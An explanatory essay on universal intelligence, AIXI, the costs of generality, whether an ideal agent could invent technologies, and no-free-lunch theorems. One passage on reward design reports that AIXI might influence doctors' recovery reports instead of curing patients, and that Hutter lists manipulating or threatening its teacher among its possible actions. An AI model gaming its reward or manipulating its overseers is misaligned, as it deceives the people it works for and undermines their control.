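# Universal Intelligence, Real-World Problem Solving and the Cost of Generality

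## Universal intelligence and the objection to it

Universal intelligence is a mathematical definition of intelligence intended to cover any agent, whether a person, a dog or a computer program. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, derived it from the informal definition that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the formal version, the "wide range" is every environment that a computer program could generate. An agent's score is based on the reward it can expect in each of these environments, with simple environments given more weight than complicated ones.

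Some people expect an agent with a high universal intelligence score to be able to invent technologies and settle hard scientific questions, because an agent that can learn to do well in almost any environment should also be able to learn to work in a chemistry laboratory. Others doubt that such breadth is worth having, since people need an agent to do well in this world, and one tuned to every possible world presumably performs less well here. How much performance it loses, if any, depends on the details of how universal intelligence is defined.

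### Agents, environments and rewards

At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The environment includes everything outside the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule, μ, that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any history. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing its next action based on the history. For the purposes of the definition, an agent is its policy, and its internal workings make no difference.

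The reward stands in for a goal. The agent always seeks more reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Legg and Hutter borrowed this approach from animal training because they did not want to fix one task in advance or assume that the agent understands instructions. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins, worth a dollar together, if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which earns an average of 50 cents a round. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, "two" is right 81% of the time, and a good agent would eventually notice this and switch.

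An agent's value in an environment, V(π, μ), is its expected total reward there. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which keeps the sums finite and means they do not have to choose how heavily to discount future rewards. They also require that the environment be computable, meaning that a program could generate its behaviour or at least its probabilities. Coin tossing qualifies because a very short program can output the probability of one half, even though no program can output a typical random sequence.

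### Weighting by simplicity

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter chose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. People reject it because it is needlessly complicated, and the designers of intelligence tests count 10 as the correct answer.

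Quantifying this preference requires a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. Program length depends on the computer, so the definition fixes one universal computer, called the reference machine. Switching to another universal computer changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two.

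Each extra bit of program then halves an environment's weight, which makes the weight 2^(−K(μ)). Read as starting beliefs about which environment one is in, these weights form the universal prior. Read as the importance of each environment in a test, they give the definition:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent with policy π. The sum Σ runs over all computable environments μ, the "wide range" of the informal definition. V(π, μ) is the agent's success in environment μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that success. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program computes K for every object. Legg and Hutter present Υ as a definition that practical tests might approximate.

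They consider how several hypothetical agents would score. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low. It is superb in one fairly complex environment, which has little weight in the measure, but useless in the rest. A simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, although it would be hopeless at chess, where positions seldom recur. A learner whose table covers the last two steps scores higher still because it can discover, for example, that an environment gives a reward whenever the agent changes its action. Adding a little planning raises the score again.

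Legg and Hutter treat each of these changes as a general improvement, which is plausible over the whole weighted sum. But the longer table takes longer to fill. If one step of experience can take ten forms, two steps can take a hundred, so the same amount of experience has to fill ten times as many rows. In an environment where one step of memory is enough, the more general learner may well be slower, which is a small example of the objection to universal intelligence.

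### AIXI

At the top of the scale stands AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier and from which the measure descends. AIXI has the highest universal intelligence by definition: it is the policy that maximises Υ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* likens it to an ideal scientist, who starts out knowing nothing about the world except that simpler hypotheses are likelier. Its life consists of one cycle, repeated:

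1. For each action open to it, AIXI predicts what would follow. It takes every program that still fits the history, works out what that program implies, and averages the results using the weights of the universal prior.
2. It plans. An action is worth the reward expected immediately plus the best reward obtainable afterwards, averaged over all the ways the environment might respond. AIXI follows these possibilities to the end of its lifetime.
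3. It acts, choosing whatever has the highest total.
4. It receives an observation and a reward and updates, dropping the programs that they contradict. Where a program gives only probabilities, its weight falls in proportion to how unlikely it made the result.

AIXI has no separate drive to explore. It tries something new when it estimates that the information will bring more reward than it loses by exploring. This estimate starts from the universal prior, which depends on the reference machine. The choice of machine matters more than the constant in K might suggest. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes unlucky choices that make AIXI misbehave drastically.

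### The objection

The objection to this breadth came up in a debate about statistics. *Bayesian Flame*, a 2009 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that frequentist methods can guarantee a rate of correct answers without any prior beliefs. A reply of 8 April 2010 accepted the guarantee but objected to what the methods give up to get it. For example, a machine might make biased coins, each of which lands on its favoured side nine times in ten. A person who sees one toss of each coin, and always says that the coin favours the side it showed, will be right about 90% of the time however the machine works. But if the machine makes only coins that favour heads, anyone who watched the tosses would notice the pattern and do better than 90%, while the person following the rule would stay at about 90%. The reply recommended the universal prior, with which a learner eventually picks up this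 regularity or any other computable one.

In the discussion that followed, a commenter made a similar complaint about the breadth of the universal prior. They argued that the best possible average across all computable environments is the wrong goal if achieving it makes an agent do worse in the environment where people actually live, and thought that it almost certainly would. (Others suggested giving the agent a record of everything observed so far, a remedy that the theorems on prediction help to assess.) It is hard to dispute that such a tradeoff would be bad, since nobody who wants a cure for a disease would accept a poorer chance of one in exchange for excellent performance in a universe that does not exist. But the claim that the tradeoff almost certainly occurs needs an argument.

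A toy case shows that the sacrifice is at least possible. Let there be three environments, of which C is the real one.

| Environment | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C (the real one) | 1/8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.6875 | 0.275 |

The generalist wins the weighted sum by a wide margin but loses in the only environment that matters. It would still win, by 0.6 to 0.275, even if it earned nothing in C. An environment can never contribute more to Υ than its weight, and the weight of a complicated environment is minute. If an agent's total falls short of the best conceivable total (the best attainable reward in every environment at once) by ε, its shortfall in environment μ can be as large as ε · 2^(K(μ)), up to all the reward available there. For C, whose weight corresponds to a complexity of three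 bits, that is 8ε. For an environment of 100 bits, ε would have to be below about 10^(−31) for the score alone to guarantee a shortfall of less than a tenth. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a high score alone about how well an agent does in any particular complicated environment, including the real world.

An agent's policy depends on the history, so the agent can behave one way in A and another way in C as soon as it can tell them apart. Good performance in one conflicts with good performance in the other only until then. Suppose that A and B reward the action "left" and C rewards "right". Before the first observation, AIXI strongly favours "left", which has three quarters of the weight against one eighth for "right". If the first observation rules out A, the odds are two to one for B over C. If the next rules out B, AIXI is as sure of C as the specialist is and can play "right"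 from then on. The specialist still has the advantage of playing "right" from the start, but somebody had to know about C to build it, as Deep Blue's designers knew the rules of chess. For an unsolved scientific problem, there may be nobody who has that knowledge.

### Universal, general and specialised agents

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three kinds of agent that differ in breadth. A universal agent does well, or learns to do well, across the computable environments as a whole, and AIXI is the extreme case. A general agent can do or learn a wide range of tasks that people care about. This is a much weaker requirement, because those tasks all come from one physical world and share a good deal of structure. A specialist is built for one environment or a narrow class of them.

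Humans are the standard example of a general agent, but they may not be especially universal. Legg and Hutter raise the possibility that humans would score no better than some machine learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is devoted to processing input from the human senses. If the rules of chess had changed, Garry Kasparov would have remained a formidable player, while Deep Blue would have needed its engineers to adapt it. This is good evidence that Kasparov was more general than Deep Blue, but no evidence that he would have coped with an arbitrary computable environment.

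Both enthusiasts and sceptics confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. An enthusiast credits universality for the success of people, who are general. A sceptic shows that universality has serious drawbacks or is unattainable and concludes that a general agent must be a poor one, although such an agent may owe its abilities to assumptions about this world that a universal agent does not make. The dispute between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis over whether general intelligence exists is partly about whether "general" means universal.

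### Three possible costs

The table shows that the generalist earns 0.7 in C, where the specialist earns 1.0, but not why. The 0.3 difference has at least three possible explanations, with very different consequences for anyone who wants to use such an agent.

The generalist may need more data. Suppose C gives a reward of 0.1 in each of ten rounds, and the generalist loses the first three while it works out which environment it is in. It then plays perfectly and finishes with 0.7. This kind of loss is temporary and matters less the longer the agent works. If C gave the same total reward over a thousand rounds, losing three of them would lower the agent's score by only 0.003. A weather forecaster is in this position, because a bad forecast does some harm, but the weather arrives regardless and the forecaster learns from it.

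Most agents have to act in order to learn, so they also lose reward on failed trials. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with another that experiments for 80 cycles, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle from then on. After 100 cycles the first has collected about 90 and the second 36. The experimenter catches up only at cycle 640. An agent can make up that kind of loss, but some trials do permanent harm. In another example, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. By the 13th round any sensible player is saying "Yes", but on the 13th "Yes" the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots the player. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the intelligent answer, given what the player knew, and consider a dullard who says "No" lucky. A trap is a situation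 that an agent cannot leave once an action has led into it. If the generalist in C runs a 30% risk of falling into a trap at the outset, its expected reward is again 0.7, but later learning cannot recover the lost 0.3.

The last possibility is that the generalist has all the information it needs but computes too slowly, so that three of C's ten deadlines pass before it has an answer. AIXI is the limiting case, since no computer can carry out its full calculation. Even for the planning step alone, looking ten cycles ahead with four possible actions and three possible responses to each means considering 12^10, or about 62 billion, sequences. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness and colleagues (2011) had to approximate both the learning and the planning to build an agent that would run.

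Υ reflects how much data and how many failed trials an agent needs, because both use up cycles in which the agent could have earned reward. The time an agent takes to choose an action has no effect on Υ. The environment in the definition waits for the next action however long it takes, so an agent that needs a second for each move gets the same score as one that needs a century, if they make the same moves.

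## Thought experiments on whether a universal agent could invent technologies

Nobody can build AIXI, so the case that it would find a cure for a disease rests on thought experiments. Hutter (2012) claims in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI could learn any learnable task, and would probably learn it better than any other unbiased agent. Some admirers go further and expect it to solve every ordinary problem that a human, or even a civilisation spanning galaxies, could solve.

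Hutter's claim depends heavily on the words "learnable" and "ordinary". If no agent could learn to cure a particular disease with the observations and actions available, AIXI's failure to cure it would not count against the claim. Hutter also acknowledged that much remained unproved. For instance, he expected AIXI to be highly creative, because creative people tend to succeed and AIXI does whatever brings success, but he noted that nobody had formalised or proved this.

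### Four premises

The argument that AIXI could invent a technology needs at least four premises:

1. The world is computable, so the true description of it is among AIXI's hypotheses.
2. Somebody can express the goal as a reward.
3. The agent's observations separate the true hypothesis from its rivals, at least where the difference affects the goal.
4. The agent can carry out the experiments that produce those observations, and can then build the invention.

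Given all four, AIXI should come to believe the truth about whatever matters to the goal, and its planning should then find a route to the technology if physics allows one. (It also has to judge that the experiments are worth their cost, which depends on its prior.)

The computability premise is probably the safest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose contributors include Legg and Hutter, assumes that a computer could simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. Most researchers accept this, although the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on new and possibly incomputable physics. Even if he is right, that probably would not stop an agent from inventing a better battery. A more technical problem is that AIXI considers only computable worlds but is incomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes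 a world that contains AIXI, and it cannot represent itself as part of the world it studies. Genewein and colleagues point to a recent extension of the theory that addresses this.

Some goals are easy to express as a reward. Hutter treats problem solving as the case where the agent receives its reward on reaching the goal, as with a chess program that gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. A computer can check who won a chess game or whether a formal proof is valid. If the goal is to cure a disease, the reward has to come from measurements or somebody's judgement, and AIXI maximises the reward it receives, whatever its designers intended. If the reward depends on doctors reporting that patients have recovered, influencing the reports may be easier than curing the patients. Hutter lists manipulating or threatening its teacher among the things AIXI might do.

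A reward that arrives only on success also gives an untrained agent little guidance. Hutter imagines Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO controlled by AIXI, with a reward based partly on its battery level and partly on its teachers' approval. The robot would start with essentially no knowledge of our world and would have to learn vision, language and movement. Hutter expects that it would run out of battery without a teacher. Fairly crude teaching would be enough, provided that the rewards tended to favor the right behavior. AIXI might therefore invent things only after a long education, which someone would have to provide.

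### What "optimal" means

The remaining premises concern evidence, and AIXI's optimality does not establish them. AIXI is optimal in that no other agent has a higher universal intelligence score. That score is an average across environments, and Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every one. Hutter adds that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Both statements compare AIXI with other agents, and all of them, including AIXI, might fail at a given problem.

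In one thought experiment, a vault has a ten-digit code and destroys its contents after one wrong attempt. If the owner picked the code at random, even the best conceivable agent has a one in ten billion chance of opening it. AIXI would probably enter something like ten zeros, because it gives more weight to environments with simple codes. That may well be the best policy on average over all possible vaults, but it would fail at almost any vault with a randomly chosen code.

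Scientific problems are rarely this hopeless, because an agent can usually make more than one attempt and find hints about the solution. But we cannot infer from an agent's optimality how many hints there are.

### A drug with two explanations

Suppose a disease kills 20% of patients within a year. Patients with high blood levels of one protein die more often, and a new drug lowers the protein. According to theory A, the protein causes the damage, so the drug will cut deaths to 10%. According to theory B, the damage releases the protein, so lowering it doesn't help, and side effects will raise deaths to 22%. Nobody has yet followed treated patients long enough to count deaths, and both theories assign the same probability to every observation on record.

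AIXI updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of the probabilities that they gave to the data:

odds after = odds before × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

For the existing data, that ratio is exactly 1. If the shortest program for A is three bits longer than the shortest program for B, the odds start at 8 to 1 in favour of B, and neither the existing data nor more thought can change them. A different reference machine could reverse the odds, even though the choice of machine has no effect on the patients.

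A trial does separate the theories. If 200 patients take the drug for a year, about 20 should die under A and about 44 under B. If exactly 20 die, the odds for A rise by a factor of (0.10/0.22)²⁰ × (0.90/0.78)¹⁸⁰, or about 22,000, to roughly 2,700 to 1.

An agent rewarded for the number of survivors would choose to run this trial. At the starting odds, giving the drug to 1,000 patients has a 1/9 chance of saving 100 lives and an 8/9 chance of losing 20, an expected loss of about 7 lives. AIXI would therefore not prescribe it routinely. Testing it on 200 people would lose between one and two lives in expectation. If 100,000 later patients would get the drug only after a good result, the trial would save about 1,100 lives in expectation. AIXI's ordinary planning includes this calculation, but running the trial still requires patients, doctors and a year.

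The example assumes that the theories agree on all existing data, but real rivals seldom agree completely. A hospital might, for instance, have records of people born with a gene that keeps the protein low. Theory A, unlike theory B, implies that fewer of them die of the disease. If no one has thought to check, a better reasoner could make progress without a trial. Inventors also don't always need to know which theory is right, since an engineer can build a good bridge without deciding between Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's. How much a universal agent could invent therefore depends on how much unused information existing observations contain.

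### Physics from a falling apple

In the short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that an enormous amount can be inferred from limited data. People on an Earth with an average IQ of 140 notice that stars have begun to brighten or dim, one every second, always by a factor of exactly 256. Read as ones and zeros, the changes form a grid of about 4.2 million bits, which takes a month and a half to arrive. Physicists and cryptographers spend years on it and arrive at two main theories, that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to fixed rules. Ten years later a second grid begins to arrive, and its first 128 bits clearly fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like what the leading automata should produce. The physicists have to make a major revision to their equations after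 the third grid, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite. He accepted that inference has a limit, since one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but he thought this limit very generous.

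Given that limit, a theory that takes 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) to write down needs roughly 8,000 bits of evidence to become a serious candidate, because it starts with a weight of about 2^(−8,000). One defender of Yudkowsky's claim guessed that general relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte and noted that a few images can supply megabytes, over a thousand times as much.

The calculation assumes that the bits in the image carry information about gravity, but fifteen years after the story, titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, argued that almost none of them do. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains almost no information. Titotal thought a superintelligence might work out from two frames of a turning apple that there are solid objects in three dimensions, and from three frames that they can accelerate. Later frames soon add much less,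 because frame 21 of a fall mostly repeats what the first 20 showed.

Steady downward acceleration also has many possible causes. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Two falling apples even seem to be evidence against Newton, since they do not visibly approach each other. The attraction between them is a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. To detect such a small force, Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kg, a rod suspended so that a tiny force would turn it, and an enclosure to keep out the wind. titotal notes that nobody runs such an experiment by accident. The evidence that favoured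 Einstein over Newton was even harder to obtain. It included the bending of starlight by about a two-thousandth of a degree, which astronomers photographed during a solar eclipse.

At the end of the post, titotal revealed that its two pictures, an apple and a field of grass, were computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

Several readers defended Yudkowsky. Some argued that a real scene of a falling apple also contains shadows, refraction and a light source, from which a superintelligence might work out the laws of light and then relativity. (An ordinary webcam records only three broad bands of colour, so it captures little information about the spectrum.) Others argued that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory when both are written out from first principles, so the apple would give no reason to prefer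 Newton's. A more sceptical reader pointed out that AIXI has to explain pixels, so it must describe the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the laws of physics. Describing those objects may take longer than describing the laws, and AIXI could prefer more complicated physics that is easier to connect to the image.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to consider a hypothesis. AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis, so if general relativity has a computable form, AIXI is already considering it before the first frame. This makes Yudkowsky's sentence true of AIXI but not very interesting. To build something, an agent must give the right theory enough weight to act on, and titotal argues convincingly that three frames of an apple cannot give Newton's theory that much weight, let alone Einstein's.

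Existing scientific records contain the results of centuries of purpose-built experiments, so they need not be equally poor. titotal agreed that an AI given the same experimental results could derive the laws of physics far faster than people did. The story is consistent with this, since its brilliant civilisation spends ten years unable to choose between two theories until a few new observations settle the matter. The humans finally invent something in the aliens' world by reading the aliens' physics papers and persuading an alien to mix some vials, which produces the first of several generations of tiny machines. The whole operation takes three alien days, or half a billion years for the much faster humans. They needed very little from the aliens, but they did need experimental results and someone to do the physical mixing.

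### The price of an experiment

In the 2019 essay *Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless*, a programmer writing as George3d6 argues that general intelligence is of little use because inventing technologies requires experiments. The title refers to the world's more than seven billion people, who are already general intelligences and most of whom can be hired for less than two dollars an hour. According to George3d6, people in the Bronze Age were intelligent enough to make steel but lacked mines, trade routes and furnaces that were hot enough. George3d6 also suggests that if Max Planck had been born into a Neolithic tribe, he might have become an unusually clever hunter.

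The essay distinguishes between detecting cancer and curing it. A program can learn to detect cancer from old scans because doctors eventually find out who had the disease. Old records don't include the results of treatments that nobody tried, and a patient who has died cannot go back and try another. George3d6 noted the limits of simulation as a substitute, since a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars could simulate one medium-sized gene for only a few nanoseconds. That leaves real-world experiments, which somebody has to pay for. In the comments, George3d6 estimated that an interesting insight might cost a few hundred million dollars and predicted that even a very advanced AI would be only a slightly better scientist.

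One critic answered that artificial minds could be faster, cheaper and better at working together than human ones, and that bottlenecks such as the speed of DNA synthesis still left much room for improvement. The critic also thought the argument proved too much, since it would apply equally to machine learning, from which George3d6 expected tremendous progress. Another critic offered AIXI as the definition of intelligence that George3d6 had said was missing, and asked for a response to Yudkowsky's story.

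The weak point in George3d6's case is the assumption that exploration is random. The comments describe "random exploration" as expensive, but AIXI tries something when it expects the information to be useful. Suppose that one of 1,000 compounds cures a disease and each trial costs a million dollars. Testing them in random order takes about 500 trials on average, or half a billion dollars. A chemist who understands the disease well enough to narrow the list to ten needs five or six. Intelligence alone accounts for this saving of about 99%, so "slightly better scientist" seems much too low an estimate. But even a perfect theorist who immediately names the right compound will usually want one trial to confirm it, and that trial takes as long as anyone else's.

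Both sides can therefore be right about different problems. When a computer can check a candidate solution in moments, as with a formal proof or a faster algorithm, progress depends almost entirely on better thinking. Several of the recent AI results that Genewein and colleagues list are like this. When each check takes years, better thinking reduces the number of checks but doesn't shorten them.

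### Limits on any inventor

Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply even to an artificial superintelligence, by which they mean a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. The right-hand column applies each limit to the search for a drug.

| Limit | What it restricts | In the search for a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of signals and computation, and the energy that computation needs | Caps how fast any computer can screen compounds |
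| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace with enough precision | Counting deaths after one year takes a year |
| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter anyone can make, how quickly and at what cost | Somebody has to be able to make the molecule |
| Observability and control | What anyone can measure, predict or steer, and how precisely | Doctors cannot track every process in a patient's cells |
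| Complexity theory | Problems that take too much computation to solve | An exact simulation of the drug in the body may take too long |
| Logic | Questions that no program can settle in every case | No general method can predict what every possible model of a cell will eventually do |

Real time, manipulation and observability would constrain AIXI as much as they constrain a human chemist, because AIXI too has to act through its environment. The complexity limit constrains any agent that people could build, but not AIXI, whose definition ignores how much computation it needs. This limit is also less strict than many of the known bounds suggest, because those bounds describe the worst case and approximate methods often do well with far less computation.

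These limits rule out an all-powerful inventor, but Genewein and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell from them which particular inventions are out of reach. Their examples of open cases are "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain, and restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. A treatment for ageing might need a forty-year trial, or someone might discover an early sign of success that appears within a month, and nobody can work out which from general limits.

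## No-free-lunch theorems and the dispute over which environments count

People who doubt that a very broad agent can work well often appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that if every possible problem counts equally, all programs that learn from labelled examples make the same average proportion of mistakes on examples they have not seen. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a matching result for programs that search for the best of many options. A search method's gains on one class of problems are offset by its losses on the others.

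Cross-validation, a standard way to choose a learning program, tests the candidates on data held back from training and picks the one that makes the fewest errors. Wolpert compared it with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one that makes the most. When all problems are weighted equally, even anti-cross-validation does as well as cross-validation.

### Eight functions

A case with three points is enough to prove the idea. Each point, a, b and c, has a label of 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions from points to labels. A learner sees the labels of a and b and guesses the label of c. One learner always guesses b's label, and another always guesses the opposite.

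| Labels of a, b, c | Learner that repeats b's label | Learner that says the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right for four of the eight functions, and a cleverer rule would do no better. Whatever labels the learner sees on a and b, exactly two functions fit them, one with a 0 at c and one with a 1. Any guess is right for one of these and wrong for the other.

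In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a short proof that, for any number of points and k possible labels, every learner gets on average a proportion 1 − 1/k of the unseen points wrong if every possible labelling has equal weight. This is because, under equal weights, the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the rest. They point out that someone who believed in equal weights could watch a blue sky for a thousand years and still think green just as likely tomorrow.

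Suppose instead that the two constant functions (all 0s and all 1s) each have weight 1/4 and the other six each have weight 1/12. The learner that repeats b's label is then right with probability 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 2/3, and the contrary learner with probability 1/3. The learners are the same as before, so the earlier tie came entirely from the weights.

Equal weights amount to a very strong belief, even though they may look neutral. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) notes that the chance of a random string of bits having a description k bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−k). For k = 100, that is less than one in 10^29. A person who gives every long list of labels the same weight is therefore almost certain, before seeing any data, that there is no pattern. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the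 assumption "misguided" and seemingly absurd in any real situation.

In his 2020 retrospective, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert treats equal weights as a tool for proving further results, including results about unequal weights, rather than as a description of the world. But he also holds that nobody can justify even cross-validation without some assumption connecting the method to the problems. This is close to David Hume's point, quoted on the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, that however often we have seen two things together, observation alone gives no reason to infer anything about cases we have not seen.

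So every learner that does better than chance relies on an assumption, and AIXI is no exception. Its assumption is the universal prior.

### Prediction under the universal prior

Lattimore and Hutter first showed that when simple functions have more weight, as in the universal prior, some learner beats guessing if it has seen the labels of all but a fixed number of points and there are enough points in total. Their proof uses a learner that predicts 1 whenever every label so far has been 1. This learner beats guessing because the function that is 1 everywhere keeps a fixed share of the weight however many points there are. They call the result "extremely weak" because it doesn't show how much better than guessing the learner does.

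They got a more useful result from a learner that applies Occam's razor directly. It picks the simplest function that fits all the labels it has seen, and uses that function to predict the others. If somebody labels a small, random fraction of a large and simply described set of points, the learner's error rate on the rest is at most about

2 × (complexity of the true function in bits) / (number of labelled examples)

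plus a few fixed terms that Lattimore and Hutter put at between 100 and 500 bits each. Suppose that the true function takes 1,000 bits to describe and that the learner sees a million labels out of a hundred million. The main term is then 2,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.2%, and the fixed terms add about another 0.1% at most. If the labels came from coin tosses, the true function would have a complexity of about a hundred million bits, and the formula would give a limit far above 100%, which is no guarantee at all. The bound is useful only where there is a pattern, and it doesn't matter what kind of pattern.

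The examples also have to cover the ground. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's illustrations, the points are the sixteen strings of four bits, in order from 0000 to 1111, and each point's label is its first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight labels sees eight 0s. The simplest explanation is that every label is 0, so it gets all the remaining points wrong. If a coin toss decides which labels to reveal, the learner will very probably find the right rule. (With only sixteen points, the choice of reference machine could upset this, and Lattimore and Hutter say so.)

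Nobody can run this learner exactly, because finding the simplest function requires computing Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. In principle, though, it is a counterexample to the claim that successful learning requires knowledge of a particular field. It uses no such knowledge and still does well wherever the true function is simple compared with the amount of data.

### Search under the universal prior

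Search is a harder case than prediction. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter studied it in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), using drug design as an example. Each possible mix of chemicals has some recovery rate, and because tests are expensive, the aim is to find the best mix in as few tests as possible. If every possible assignment of recovery rates to mixes gets equal weight, a method that moves towards higher rates finds the best mix no sooner, on average, than one that moves towards lower rates.

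Search methods can also perform equally well on average when functions have unequal weights. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint showed that this happens exactly when any two functions whose values are rearrangements of each other have equal weight. They thought problems of practical interest were unlikely to meet this condition. But the weights of 1/4 and 1/12 in the example above meet it, because they depend only on how many 1s a function contains. A learner who repeats b's label benefits from those weights, while someone looking for a point labelled 1 is equally likely to find one whichever point they try first.

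Everitt and colleagues proved that, under the universal prior, some search strategies do better than others whenever the set of options is large enough. A function with its single 1 at the first point is simpler than one with its single 1 at an arbitrary point deep in the list, so a searcher does better by checking the first point early. They also proved limits on how much a searcher can gain this way.

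The limit comes from needle-in-a-haystack functions, where one option works and all the others fail identically. In the earlier example, one of 1,000 compounds cures a disease. Specifying that compound takes only about 10 bits, whereas an arbitrary list of which compounds work would take 1,000 bits. Each needle function is therefore simple and has substantial weight in the universal prior. With a million compounds, each needle function takes about 20 bits and has roughly a thousandth of the weight, but there are a thousand times as many of them, so together they keep a fixed share of the prior however many compounds there are.

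No method can search cleverly for a needle in a haystack, because each failed test rules out one option and provides no information about the rest. If all positions are equally likely, finding the needle among N options takes (N + 1)/2 tests on average. It follows that under the universal prior, the expected number of tests grows in proportion to N for every method, including those no computer could run.

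Everitt and colleagues have a second argument for computable methods. A short program can simulate a given search method on every possible function and print the one on which it does worst. That function is therefore nearly as simple as the method, and the universal prior weights it accordingly. However, the guaranteed loss can be extremely small. For a method with a 100-bit description, the argument guarantees only on the order of N/2^100 tests, and they warn against overinterpreting this result. One method may still need far fewer tests than another.

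These theorems mainly undermine the hope that a preference for simplicity is enough to make experiments efficient. A chemist searches well because similar molecules tend to behave similarly and because some are known to act on the relevant protein. These are facts about chemistry that don't follow from Occam's razor. A universal agent could learn them from data, but until then it would run many more failed trials than the chemist.

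### How simple real data are

Goldblum and colleagues used compression to test whether real data looks like coin tosses, which would make the equal weights of the no-free-lunch theorems realistic. A model that predicts labels well can also be used to store them compactly, since a label that the model gave a high probability takes few bits to record. They added the size of the compressed model to the size of the encoded labels and compared the total with the size of the raw labels. For most of the data tables they tried, and for two standard collections of photographs, the total was much smaller, which would almost never happen with random labels.

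Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether different fields have structure in common. They used convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. They turned rows of tables into images, with one pixel per column, and trained a small convolutional network on them. The tasks included predicting clicks and airline delays, where it doesn't matter which columns are next to each other. The network still performed well, and a mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of what it had learned accounted for most of its success.

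Language models have a similar bias. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained copies of the earlier model GPT-2, with random parameters, produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should not influence how people build models. Their evidence against weighting all problems equally is strong. It is weaker evidence that one learner suits every problem, because people usually collect and publish a dataset when they expect to find a pattern in it. Data on failed drug candidates, which may have little pattern to find, are less likely to become a benchmark. The experiment with tables shows that a network designed for images can do well on them, but not whether a network designed for tables would have done better.

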